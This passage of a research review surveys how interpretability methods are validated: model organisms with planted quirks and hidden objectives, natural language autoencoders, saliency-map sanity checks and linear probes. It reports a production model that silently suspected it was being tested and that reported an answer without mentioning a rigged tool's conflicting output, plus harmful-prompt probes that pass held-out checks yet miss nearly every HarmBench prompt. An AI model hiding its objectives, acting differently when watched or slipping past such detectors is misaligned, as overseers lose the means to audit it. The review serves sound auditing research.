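One possible explanation is that some training methods plant a behaviour more strongly, which makes it easier to find. AuditBench doesn't control for this, but Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) did in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They trained 61 organisms from two small models, OLMo2-1B and gemma-3-1b-it, with three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and mentioning submarines when a conversation turned to the military. They adjusted the training until the different versions of each quirk appeared about equally often. All but one, which was slightly weaker, were within six percentage points of a reference version. The quirks almost never appeared on unrelated prompts.

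Six of the seven training methods add the quirk to a finished model. They train it on transcripts, documents or pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer (direct preference optimisation, or DPO), each with or without unrelated data mixed in. For the seventh, "integrated" method, Szablewski and colleagues altered part of the preference data from OLMo's original training and reran that stage. This method is the closest to how an unwanted habit might arise in a real model.

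The researchers then applied four methods: activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens. The logit lens turns activations from a middle layer directly into scores for the next token, and the Jacobian lens is a refinement of it. In the main tests, the researchers could use each method to compare the organism with the model it came from. This makes the task easier, but auditors of a newly developed model often have no such model for comparison.

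The quirks varied widely in how easily they could be read, even though the behaviour was equally strong. Activation oracles identified the quirk about 41% of the time across the trained organisms, but only about 11% in the integrated versions, which were also among the hardest to read by steering. Szablewski and colleagues also made harder targets by distillation, where a fresh model learns the quirk from an organism's replies. The oracles' accuracy on these models fell to about 16% overall, and to 6% when the organism supplying the replies had learned its quirk through DPO added after the original training.

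Few other patterns were consistent. In eight comparisons on OLMo models, mixing in unrelated data made the quirk harder for oracles to read in two, easier in two, and made little difference in four. Ranking the training methods by how readable they left the quirk gave a similar order in OLMo and Gemma for the Italian food quirk, but not for the cake quirk. Generating new training data for the submarine quirk also changed how readable it was, even with the training method and the strength of the behaviour held fixed. Shuffling the order of the data changed the scores very little, so chance differences between training runs don't seem to explain these results, but the researchers tried this only on the cake quirk.

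These models have about one billion weights and harmless quirks, so the exact figures may not apply to larger models. AuditBench found similarly large differences between training methods at 70 billion weights, but it did not match the strength of the behaviour. Neither study gives much reason to expect that a score from one kind of model organism will hold for another.

### Traces and damage left by training

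Training on a narrow topic can leave traces that have little to do with how the model carries out the behaviour. Minder and colleagues studied these traces in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They steered each fine-tuned model with an amplified version of the average difference between its activations and the original model's. Szablewski and colleagues report that this was often enough to reveal the planted behaviour. A method that succeeds by detecting such traces may find nothing in a model that picked up a similar behaviour gradually from varied data.

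Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, propose checking for this before using an organism as a test. They compare the organism with its original model on three criteria:

- The behaviour should appear when its trigger is present and not when the trigger is removed.
- The organism should keep its general abilities. Wang, Bau and Wallace measure these with a multiple-choice knowledge test (MMLU) and a test of conversation quality (MT-Bench).
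- Its outputs and activations should look natural. A judge shouldn't be able to tell its reasoning on school mathematics problems from the original model's, and the average activation difference on unrelated text shouldn't decode into words about the planted behaviour.

Several published organisms do poorly on these checks. Wang, Bau and Wallace examined 80 organisms from a suite called Pando, which follow hidden rules for yes-or-no decisions such as whether to buy a car. The organisms scored 86% as high as the original model on conversation quality and 47% as high on naturalness of reasoning. One organism, trained to answer in a single word, gave no explanation when asked for one. An investigator may fail on such a model because the model has lost an ordinary model's ability to explain itself. The test is then unrealistically hard, as InterpBench may have been for EAP.

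The evidence is mixed on whether more realistic organisms are harder to read. If they always were, published success rates could serve as upper limits. Among 19 organisms from the Lottery suite, the logit lens did better on those that had kept more general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Wang, Bau and Wallace also planted three medical-reasoning biases in Llama-3.1-8B. For a racial bias, the Jacobian lens showed more relevant words in organisms that had kept more medical accuracy (0.49), but for a gender bias it showed fewer in organisms that had kept more conversation quality (−0.40). These are only correlations, as Wang, Bau and Wallace acknowledge, and they don't give a simple way to correct for realism.

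Their practical advice is to prefer DPO to supervised fine-tuning, to avoid mixing in general chat data, and to average the trained weights with the original ones:

W = (1 − q) · W(original) + q · W(trained)

At q = 1 the organism is unchanged, and at q = 0 the behaviour is gone. In one organism with an age bias, the bias was as frequent at q = 0.8 as at q = 1, while the model's other abilities moved back towards the original's. At q = 0.6 and below, the bias became too rare. The advice on chat data conflicts with a recommendation by Minder and colleagues, who found that mixing in chat data reduces the traces in activations. The medical organisms had almost no such traces to remove, and mixing made the reasoning less natural in all six comparisons.

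Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every method on model organisms trained in many ways, with the planted behaviour equally strong in each. This would expose methods that work on only one kind of organism, but it would not show which kind, if any, resembles an ordinary model.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

A more direct check is to use behaviour that arose by itself, as in the prediction test by Karvonen and colleagues. In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained a short program containing the function randomNum(max, min) and said that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the true range is 2 to 11. The model made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters a and b, so the misleading names were evidently responsible.

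Each experiment tests a claim that a particular edit would substantially change the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues counted a claim as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and false if the change was at most 15 points. The AI agent judged how likely each claim was to be true, either from the conversation alone or with the help of an activation oracle, an SAE or a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in words. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, access to a tool changed the agent's AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004, depending on the tool and settings, and none of these changes was distinguishable from zero.

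Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted behaviours are easier because they stand out. A model trained to hide a secret word may have that word active at the start of its reply even though the word isn't in the prompt. In the randomNum case, the cause was already in the prompt, so a tool that outputs "max" and "min" adds little. The agent needed to know that the names caused the mistake. The natural language autoencoder's output included a causal link of this kind for only 0.6% of the claims in which the edit did change the behaviour.

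This explanation is plausible, but the comparison with auditing games changes both the type of behaviour and the task. In the games, the task is to identify a planted behaviour. In the study by Karvonen and colleagues, it was to predict whether an edit would change a natural one. A tool could be good at identifying behaviours and poor at predicting the effects of edits, whether the behaviours are planted or natural. Running the prediction task on model organisms would help separate the two explanations. It is also unclear how much predictions could have improved, since some effects may be unpredictable without running the experiment.

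### Reading activations as text

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) have had the most thorough testing on both planted and natural behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build one from two copies of the model under study. The verbaliser, V, turns an activation vector h into a few paragraphs of text. The reconstructor, R, tries to recover the vector from the text alone. Training reduces the average squared error:

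L = E[ ‖h − R(V(h))‖² ]

The researchers report that reconstructions from their finished NLAs recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in activations. This measure does not reward true statements, and the descriptions often include false details about the text the model was reading. General themes are more reliable, as are claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the work, reports that agents with an NLA found the Marks organism's hidden objective in 12% to 15% of runs without access to the model's training data. Without an NLA, they found it in less than 3% of runs, even with other interpretability tools. This improves on the earlier SAE result because the researchers trained the NLA only on generic text. However, they chose a layer where previous research on this organism had already located a feature for reward-model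 bias, and an NLA trained on a later layer identified individual biases but not their common cause. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. Anthropic calls the auditing game a toy model of misalignment and interprets the result cautiously.

The evidence from Claude Opus 4.6, a production model, comes instead from individual cases. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. NLA descriptions referred to the user's supposed native language well before the reply switched to it, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response. In a second case, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a problem whose answer is 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. NLA descriptions suggested that the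 model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. A separate method, which traces how SAE features influence the output, supported this.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used NLAs to detect when Opus 4.6 suspected that it was being tested but didn't say so. The model's suspicions can't be observed directly, so they checked whether the NLA's reports of suspicion changed in the expected direction. These reports were more common on tests than in ordinary use, and they rose or fell when the researchers steered the model towards or away from the idea of being tested. They also tended to fall when the prompts became more realistic. On a test involving blackmail, though, the model voiced suspicion in more transcripts than the NLA flagged, apparently because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response.

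These cases are better evidence that the method transfers to an ordinary model than another success on a model with a planted behaviour would be, because the confirmation came from outside the NLA. But they are case studies, so they don't provide a success rate, and it is unclear how much the NLA contributed. Karvonen and colleagues described four of the published behaviours to two older Claude models without giving the cause. For every behaviour, each model included the NLA's suggested cause in its first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. The NLA may have been right about the Russian replies, but an investigator could have thought of the same explanation without it.

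In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) scored the same NLAs on planted and natural information in Qwen3-8B. On the natural tasks, Qwen3-8B was better at judging when a book was written, a blogger's age group or an essay writer's native language from NLA descriptions than from the original text. Recovery of planted secret words kept improving for most of the training, as did detection of concepts that the researchers had added to the activations. But scores on dating books and on identifying the techniques behind mathematical answers rose at first and then declined. Someone who used secret words to decide when to stop training would therefore have ended up with an NLA that was worse at some natural tasks than an earlier version.

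A success on a model organism is therefore good evidence that a method can find that kind of behaviour in a model trained in that way, but it gives no reliable success rate for ordinary models. This matters most when an audit finds nothing. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and uses a method that never raises a false alarm. If the method finds hidden behaviours 51% of the time, the average on AuditBench's easiest group, finding nothing lowers the chance to 33%. If it finds them 22% of the time, the average on the hardest group, the chance falls only to 44%. Nobody knows which group, if either, a newly trained commercial model resembles.

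## Do attribution maps show what the model learned?

To test input attribution without planting a behaviour, researchers can replace the trained network with one that has learned nothing and see whether the explanation changes. They have done this mostly with image classifiers, where the attribution scores form a picture called an attribution map or saliency map.

### How the methods assign scores

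Let S(x) be the score that a classifier gives to one class, such as a species of bird, for an image x. The simplest map is the gradient of that score:

E_grad(x) = ∂S/∂x

Each pixel gets the rate at which the class score would change if that pixel changed slightly. As in edge attribution patching, the gradient can be near zero for a pixel that matters a great deal. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline x̄, often a black image, to the real image. It then multiplies the average by the difference between the two:

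E_IG(x) = (x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

Suppose a model outputs 2x₁ − x₂. At the input (3, 4), the gradient is (2, −1), which is the model's weights. Integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) gives (6, −4). These scores add up to 2, the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the baseline, but they depend on the input values as well as the weights.

Guided backpropagation changes how the gradient is calculated. The ordinary calculation passes a signal backwards through the network from the output. Many networks contain ReLUs, units that let positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero, and the calculation blocks the signal at every ReLU that output zero. Guided backpropagation also removes negative signals at each ReLU. This makes the map much cleaner, but the result is no longer the gradient of the score.

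Grad-CAM produces a coarser map. The last convolutional layer of an image network outputs a set of grids Aᵏ, each showing where one learned pattern occurs in the image. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each grid to get a weight αₖ, and the map is ReLU(Σ αₖAᵏ). Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this map by the one from guided backpropagation to recover fine detail.

### Randomising the weights and the labels

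Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two randomisation tests. In the first, they replaced a network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the map at each stage with the original. They also randomised layers one at a time, leaving the others intact. In the second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images. If its maps look like those of a properly trained network, they can't be showing how images relate to their labels.

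The weight test covered Inception v3, a classifier trained on the ImageNet photographs, and smaller networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). The label test used only the smaller networks. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps by the rank correlation of their pixel scores, with and without their plus or minus signs, and by two measures of visual similarity. One, the structural similarity index (SSIM), is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

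Gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed the weight test because their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. In the label test, the guided backpropagation map changed, but most of the digit still had positive scores.

The result for integrated gradients depended on the measure. After the researchers randomised several blocks of Inception v3, the outline of a bird was still visible, and the rank correlation with the original map stayed high when they used absolute values. When they used signed values, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. A person looking at the map's overall shape could easily miss this change.

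### Why an outline can pass for an explanation

An edge detector marks sharp changes in an image's brightness without using a trained model, yet Adebayo and colleagues found that its output looked strikingly like several of the saliency maps. Edges often coincide with the object that a person expects the classifier to use, so a map that traces edges seems reasonable.

The researchers showed how this can happen in a very small network. The network slides one 3 × 3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to active ReLUs. In an even patch of sky, the nearby ReLUs are all active or all inactive, so every pixel has the same gradient. At an edge, only some are active, so the gradient differs from that of the surrounding pixels. The edge therefore shows up in the map even if the filter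 is random.

Integrated gradients maps can also resemble the original after the weights are randomised because the method multiplies by x − x̄, the input minus the baseline. MNIST images have a black background, so with a black baseline every background pixel scores exactly zero whatever the weights are, and the shape of the digit appears in any map. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) removed the multiplier and repeated the weight test on Inception. The maps looked random from the third randomised layer onwards, and their SSIM with the original was about half that of the usual version. They recommend looking at maps with and without the multiplier.

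Guided backpropagation fails because of its altered backward pass. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) examined eight methods that replace the gradient with other backward rules. For all of them except DeepLIFT, including guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the map did not depend on the weights of the later layers. Such a map can't show how the later layers choose between classes that share the same early features. According to a theory in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025), these maps show the input information used in a decision, and reading them as importance scores is a mistake.

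### The argument over the test

The weight test assumes that a trained and an untrained network should produce different maps. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that on some tasks they shouldn't. An MNIST image contains only a digit on a black background. An untrained network can still respond more to the digit than to the background, so correct maps of both networks would highlight the digit. The similarity is then due to the task and doesn't count against the method.

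They therefore designed tasks on which the two correct maps would differ. In one, they picked a random half of the MNIST digits, deleted the bottom half of each, and trained a network to tell cut digits from whole ones. In another, they put a rectangle or a circle next to the digit in some images, then trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. In a third, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation now gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks. In the tasks with several objects, both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient highlighted the object that determined the label.

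These results rest on visual inspection and cover only two methods. They are also compatible with Sixt and colleagues' finding, because Yona and Greenfeld designed their tasks so that the early layers of a trained network would differ from those of a random one, and a method that is insensitive only to the later layers would still reflect that difference. But the results do show that one failure on MNIST or ImageNet isn't enough to dismiss a method for every use. Chaszczewicz (2023) also concludes, in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, that a failed check applies to a particular combination of method, network and task.

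Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two more problems. First, the test favors noisy maps. SSIM depends on how much two maps vary together, and two maps of random static don't vary together at all, so a method that returned static would get an almost perfect score. Gradient maps of deep ReLU networks are known to be noisy, which may have helped them do well.

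Second, randomising a network from the top leaves some of its behaviour in place. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, so a correct map is blank there before and after randomisation. ResNet-34 has skip connections that carry activations past each block of layers. Randomising some of its layers left the class scores strongly correlated with the originals, so a correct map should change only a little.

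Binder and colleagues also compared the methods by blurring the regions that each map scored highest and measuring how far the classifier's confidence fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better than the gradient and integrated gradients, which is nearly the reverse of the ranking from weight randomisation. They acknowledge that blurring has its own problem, because it produces images unlike those the network was trained on. A map that marks the most prominent parts of the main object might also do well on this test without reflecting much of the classifier's decision.

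They recommend using the weight test only as pass or fail. Passing shows that a method's maps depend on the weights in some way, but not that the dependence is correct. It is also fairly easy to design a method that passes. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) changed LRP and another existing method to use the gradients of all the class scores instead of just one, and both then passed.

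### The same tests on text and object detectors

Kokhlikyan and colleagues ran the tests on BERT, an early transformer, which they had trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. After they randomised the weights, the median similarity between the new integrated-gradients scores and the originals was about zero. This time, keeping the multiplier made little difference. The researchers summed the scores across each token's vector into a single number. The positive and negative contributions of the input largely cancel in that sum, and a word vector has no visible outline that could appear in the scores. Their figures come from only about ten examples, but the explanation is convincing. Integrated gradients can fail a visual check on photographs and pass on text because of how people display the scores.

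The design of the network can matter as much as the type of data. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) tested guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, each with and without smoothing, on three networks that locate objects in photographs. They scored the maps from randomised networks out of 7, based on six visual properties such as whether the maps still traced edges. All four methods scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD, an older detector. On Faster R-CNN, also older, integrated gradients scored 5 and guided backpropagation scored 1. They concluded that the result depends more on the detector than on the method.

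At least one of these passes occurs because EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs. Guided backpropagation therefore has nothing to modify and computes the ordinary gradient, so its result on this detector is not evidence that the method works.

The evidence is thin in other ways. The scores are subjective and come from 15 detections. Padmanabhan and colleagues state in one place that all the methods passed the weight test and in another that Faster R-CNN failed it. They ran the label test only on SSD, using sonar images of marine debris, and no method failed.

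### Planted cues

Randomisation shows whether a map changes. To test whether a map is correct, researchers have chosen a cue and trained classifiers to rely on it. This gives a partial ground truth, because the researchers know which part of the image determines the answer.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network on images that showed every bird against sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network could tell sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy when no animal was present, so it had learned the background. They compared the maps from 15 attribution methods with an ideal map that gave all the credit to the background. For 13 of the methods, the structural similarity (SSIM) to the ideal map was between 0.44 and 0.70, far above the value for random maps. The other two scored below 0.08.

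Attribution maps were much less useful for finding mislabelled training images. The researchers flipped 10% of the labels, then compared the map for each mislabelled image with the map from a network that had seen the same image correctly labelled. The SSIM between the two maps was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, so the maps gave little sign of the error.

They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. Participants saw predictions and maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model. The median rating for the model that relied on backgrounds was 2 or 3, depending on the attribution method, compared with 3 or 4 for a normal model. Most participants noticed that the maps highlighted something unexpected but didn't firmly reject the model. When participants rejected a model trained on mislabelled data, it was mostly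 because of its wrong predictions.

Two years later, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran a harder test in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added one of three cues (a small hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They counted a model as relying on a cue if adding it to other images moved more than 85% of them into the associated class. They also trained normal models, for which the figure was below 10%, and showed them images with the cue. A correct map should highlight the tag for models that rely on it, but not for normal models. The table gives the average SSIM between each method's maps and an ideal map that marks only the tag.

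| Method | Hand X-rays, model relies on tag | Hand X-rays, model ignores tag | Dogs, model relies on tag | Dogs, model ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad (gradient averaged over noisy copies) | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the dog photographs, the maps highlighted the tag about as strongly when the model ignored it as when the model relied on it. The plain gradient, which had passed both randomisation tests, had a slightly higher score when the model ignored the tag. A researcher who saw only the map of a normal model could easily have reported a fault that didn't exist, a clear case of silent failure. This also casts doubt on the 2020 result with backgrounds, since a map may highlight a cue for reasons unrelated to the model's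 reliance on it.

All the methods struggled with the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it. A cue that nobody suspects is even harder to detect, because the person checking the model may only look at images that don't contain it. In a study with 200 participants, those who saw SmoothGrad maps gave the faulty model a median rating of 3 out of 5, whether or not the researchers had warned them about possible cues. The only group that clearly rejected the model had received the warning and used TCAV, which measures how far a class depends on a concept the user names in advance. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) uses a different measure and argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown cues after all.

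These experiments used images. Adebayo and colleagues cite a similar study of text classifiers by Bastings and colleagues, who found that the success of an attribution method varied with the task, the type of cue and other properties of the dataset.

### Speech

Attribution is difficult for sound because even a short recording consists of tens of thousands of numbers, none of which means much alone. *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether standard methods at least give consistent results. The researchers trained wav2vec2, a pretrained speech model, nine times on each task with different random seeds. The tasks were identifying the speaker, the speaker's gender, and the intent of a spoken command (its action, object and location). All the models were at least 99% accurate.

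For each pair of models, Shen and colleagues took the 20% of the input that scored highest for each model and calculated the overlap. Random scores would overlap by about 20%. They tried the gradient, integrated gradients and two methods that alter parts of the input. Feature ablation silences one segment at a time, and LIME fits a simple model to the effects of many random alterations. The overlap was below 60% in nearly every case. Integrated gradients was usually the most consistent but stayed under 50% for most tasks, while LIME was often barely better than random. Adding up the scores over longer stretches of sound, or over whole words, didn't help.

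The exception was silencing whole words from the start instead of scoring tiny segments and adding up the scores, which made the methods much more consistent on the intent tasks. A command such as "turn on the lights" depends on particular words, so silencing one of them has a large effect on any model that has learned the task. On speaker and gender identification, where the evidence is spread over the whole recording, no combination of method and input format was consistently reliable. In effect, the methods carried over to speech only where the task resembled a text task.

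Low overlap doesn't prove that the scores were wrong. Shen and colleagues assume that equally accurate models use the same parts of a recording, but a voice gives many clues to gender. If the nine models rely on different clues, a correct method would also give nine different results. The models' predictions agreed only modestly on the few recordings where at least one model got the gender wrong, which suggests that the models weren't identical. High overlap wouldn't prove the scores correct either, since an edge detector would give the same result for every model.

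### A limit on what the scores can reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some attribution methods can't reliably answer a very common question, namely what happens to the output if one feature of the input changes. The theorem covers every method with two properties:

- Completeness means that the scores for an input add up to the model's output on that input minus its average output on the baseline.
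- Linearity means that if the model simply adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

Integrated gradients has both properties. So does SHAP, a popular method that averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

Two models with a single feature show the problem. Let the baseline be 0 and the input be 1. In model A, the output equals the feature. In model B, the output rises twice as fast, reaching 1.5 when the feature is 0.75, then falls at the same rate to 1 at the input. Both outputs go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so a method that satisfies completeness must give the feature an attribution of 1 in both models. But raising the feature slightly above 1 increases A's output and decreases B's. If the feature is an applicant's credit score and a higher output means a better chance of getting a loan,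 the applicant should raise the score slightly under A and lower it slightly under B, even though the attributions are the same.

The theorem generalises this. Pick any two ways in which the output might depend on a feature near the input, and any rule for deciding between them from the attribution scores. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the rule's worst-case success rate across models that have the second behaviour, and specificity is its worst-case success rate across models that have the first. A coin flip gets 0.5 on both, and no rule is guaranteed to beat that.

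The proof assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the input, with a baseline that includes values outside the range in question. It also assumes that the set of possible models includes ones that combine any behaviour near the input with a simple piecewise linear function elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this second assumption, but linear models, which most attribution methods describe correctly, don't.

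The guarantee concerns the worst-case model, so ordinary trained networks could be much easier to explain. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They checked whether attribution scores could predict whether increasing or decreasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images. The image result is probably less damaging than it sounds, because each feature was a single pixel and people usually read a map by region.

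The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient, because the gradient lacks completeness. For a small enough change in one feature, the gradient always gives the right answer, but how small depends on the model, and people often want to know about larger changes. Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of a study of cancer trials in which researchers took SHAP values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the measured survival benefit. The theorem shows that SHAP values near zero don't justify that conclusion.

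Their alternative is to change the feature and run the model again. They count a model as sensitive to a feature if a 5% change in the feature can move the output by more than 1%. If the output can't change faster than the input, their formula gives a 92% chance of detecting a sensitive model with five random changes to one feature, and no false alarms. Testing ten features together, such as the pixels of a watermark, takes roughly 20,000 runs for a detection rate above 90%, and the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features. Direct testing is therefore practical for checking a specific suspicion, but not for searching a whole image for a cue nobody has thought of.

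## Does a probe or steering vector fitted on one dataset work on another?

Researchers usually fit a probe or steering vector on one dataset and then reuse it on other inputs, whereas attribution methods compute new scores for each input.

### Training a linear probe

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation vector h by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

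p = σ(w · h + b)

Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and the function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. With w = (2, −1), b = −0.5 and h = (1, 0.5), the sum is 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, so p is σ(1), or about 0.73.

Researchers first run labelled texts through the language model, whose own weights stay fixed, and record the activations at one layer. They then adjust w and b to minimise the average of

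L = −[ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

where y is 1 for texts that have the property and 0 for the rest. The loss is largest when the probe is confident and wrong. To use the probe as a detector, they also choose a threshold and flag every text that scores above it. Accuracy depends on that threshold. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a probe can have an excellent AUROC and poor accuracy.

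### Information the model doesn't use

In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) used a memory task to show that a model can fail to use information that a probe can read. Each prompt randomly pairs eight nouns with eight action words, adds 64 random tokens as a distraction, and then asks for the action paired with one of the nouns. OPT-1.3B, a small open model, got nearly half of these questions wrong. For those questions, a linear probe recovered the right action from the model's activations 65% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. Across the 14 models that made enough mistakes to measure, probes averaged about 32% on such questions.

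To test whether the information read by the probe can affect the answer, the researchers used a similar version of the task and steered each of eight models from the answer it gave towards the one the probe read. Accuracy rose in all eight, by 17 percentage points on average, but by only 4 points in DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. Even steering towards the true answer corrected only 18% of that model's errors.

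### Control tasks

A probe can also learn the task by itself instead of reading an answer that the model has worked out. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, where a probe labels each word in a sentence with one of 45 tags, such as singular noun. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. The activations can't contain these tags, since the researchers made them up, so a probe can only succeed by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

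selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On activations from ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe had a selectivity of 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units was just as accurate on the real task, but its selectivity was only 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5, so its high accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also rank layers differently than accuracy does. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because the word is easier to identify from the first layer.

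According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, low selectivity leaves it unclear whether a probe has used the intended property or something else. Accuracy alone is an even weaker guide, since a probe can succeed on a BERT model with random weights. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for controls but objects to the control task used to measure selectivity. That task always gives a word like "love" the same tag, although in real text it is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. The best way to solve the control task is therefore pure memorisation, which makes it a poor match for the real task.

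Controls can instead test for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether patching in an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position, which preserves the relationship between position and label but removes any other relationship between activation and label. All 50 real probes did better than their controls, with AUROC higher by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

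Researchers can build such a control only for a shortcut they have already thought of. Random labels don't help if the intended property and another property occur together throughout the training data. A probe that has learned the wrong property will be both accurate and selective, and will fail only on new data where the two properties occur separately.

### A silent failure in detecting harmful prompts

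Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found what looks like such a failure. They trained support vector machines, a standard type of classifier, as probes on the final-layer activation at the last token of each prompt. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. They then applied each probe unchanged to another harmless dataset, Dolly, and two harmful ones, HarmBench and AdvBench. The table gives the percentage of prompts the probes classified correctly for the largest model in each family.

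| Model | Harmful training set | Held-out prompts from the training sets | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | BeaverTailsEval | 100.0 | 79.2 | 16.5 | 21.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 89.8 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 85.6 | 13.0 | 16.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
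| Qwen2.5-72B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 87.6 | 21.0 | 36.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.8 | 2.5 | 6.9 |

The second Gemma probe labelled every HarmBench prompt harmless. It was right 99.4% of the time on held-out prompts from its own training sets, so its developers would have had no warning of this failure. In use, it would have raised few alarms, just as a working probe would if few requests were harmful.

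To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues first trained a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases. On held-out prompts from the same datasets, its accuracy was between 84% and 100%, and usually above 95%. A classifier can therefore separate these datasets by vocabulary alone, though this doesn't show that the probes did so.

Next, they asked GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of each harmful prompt while keeping its grammar and length, so that a request to make a bomb became one to make bread. Probes trained on the original prompts correctly labelled only 8% to 37% of these sanitised prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o then paraphrased the sanitised prompts, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. With AdvBench, the probe for Gemma-3-4B flagged nearly all the original prompts, 76% of the sanitised ones and 17% of the paraphrased ones, so removing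 the harm made less difference than changing the phrasing.

Single words could also mislead the probes. On XSTest, which includes safe questions that contain alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process, the probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of prompts as harmful. Using an earlier layer, a different classifier or a model without chat training didn't solve the problem. Yet three of the models classified at least 96.5% of prompts correctly when asked directly whether they were harmful, so the probes missed a distinction that these models could make.

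### How much of the failure is due to the threshold?

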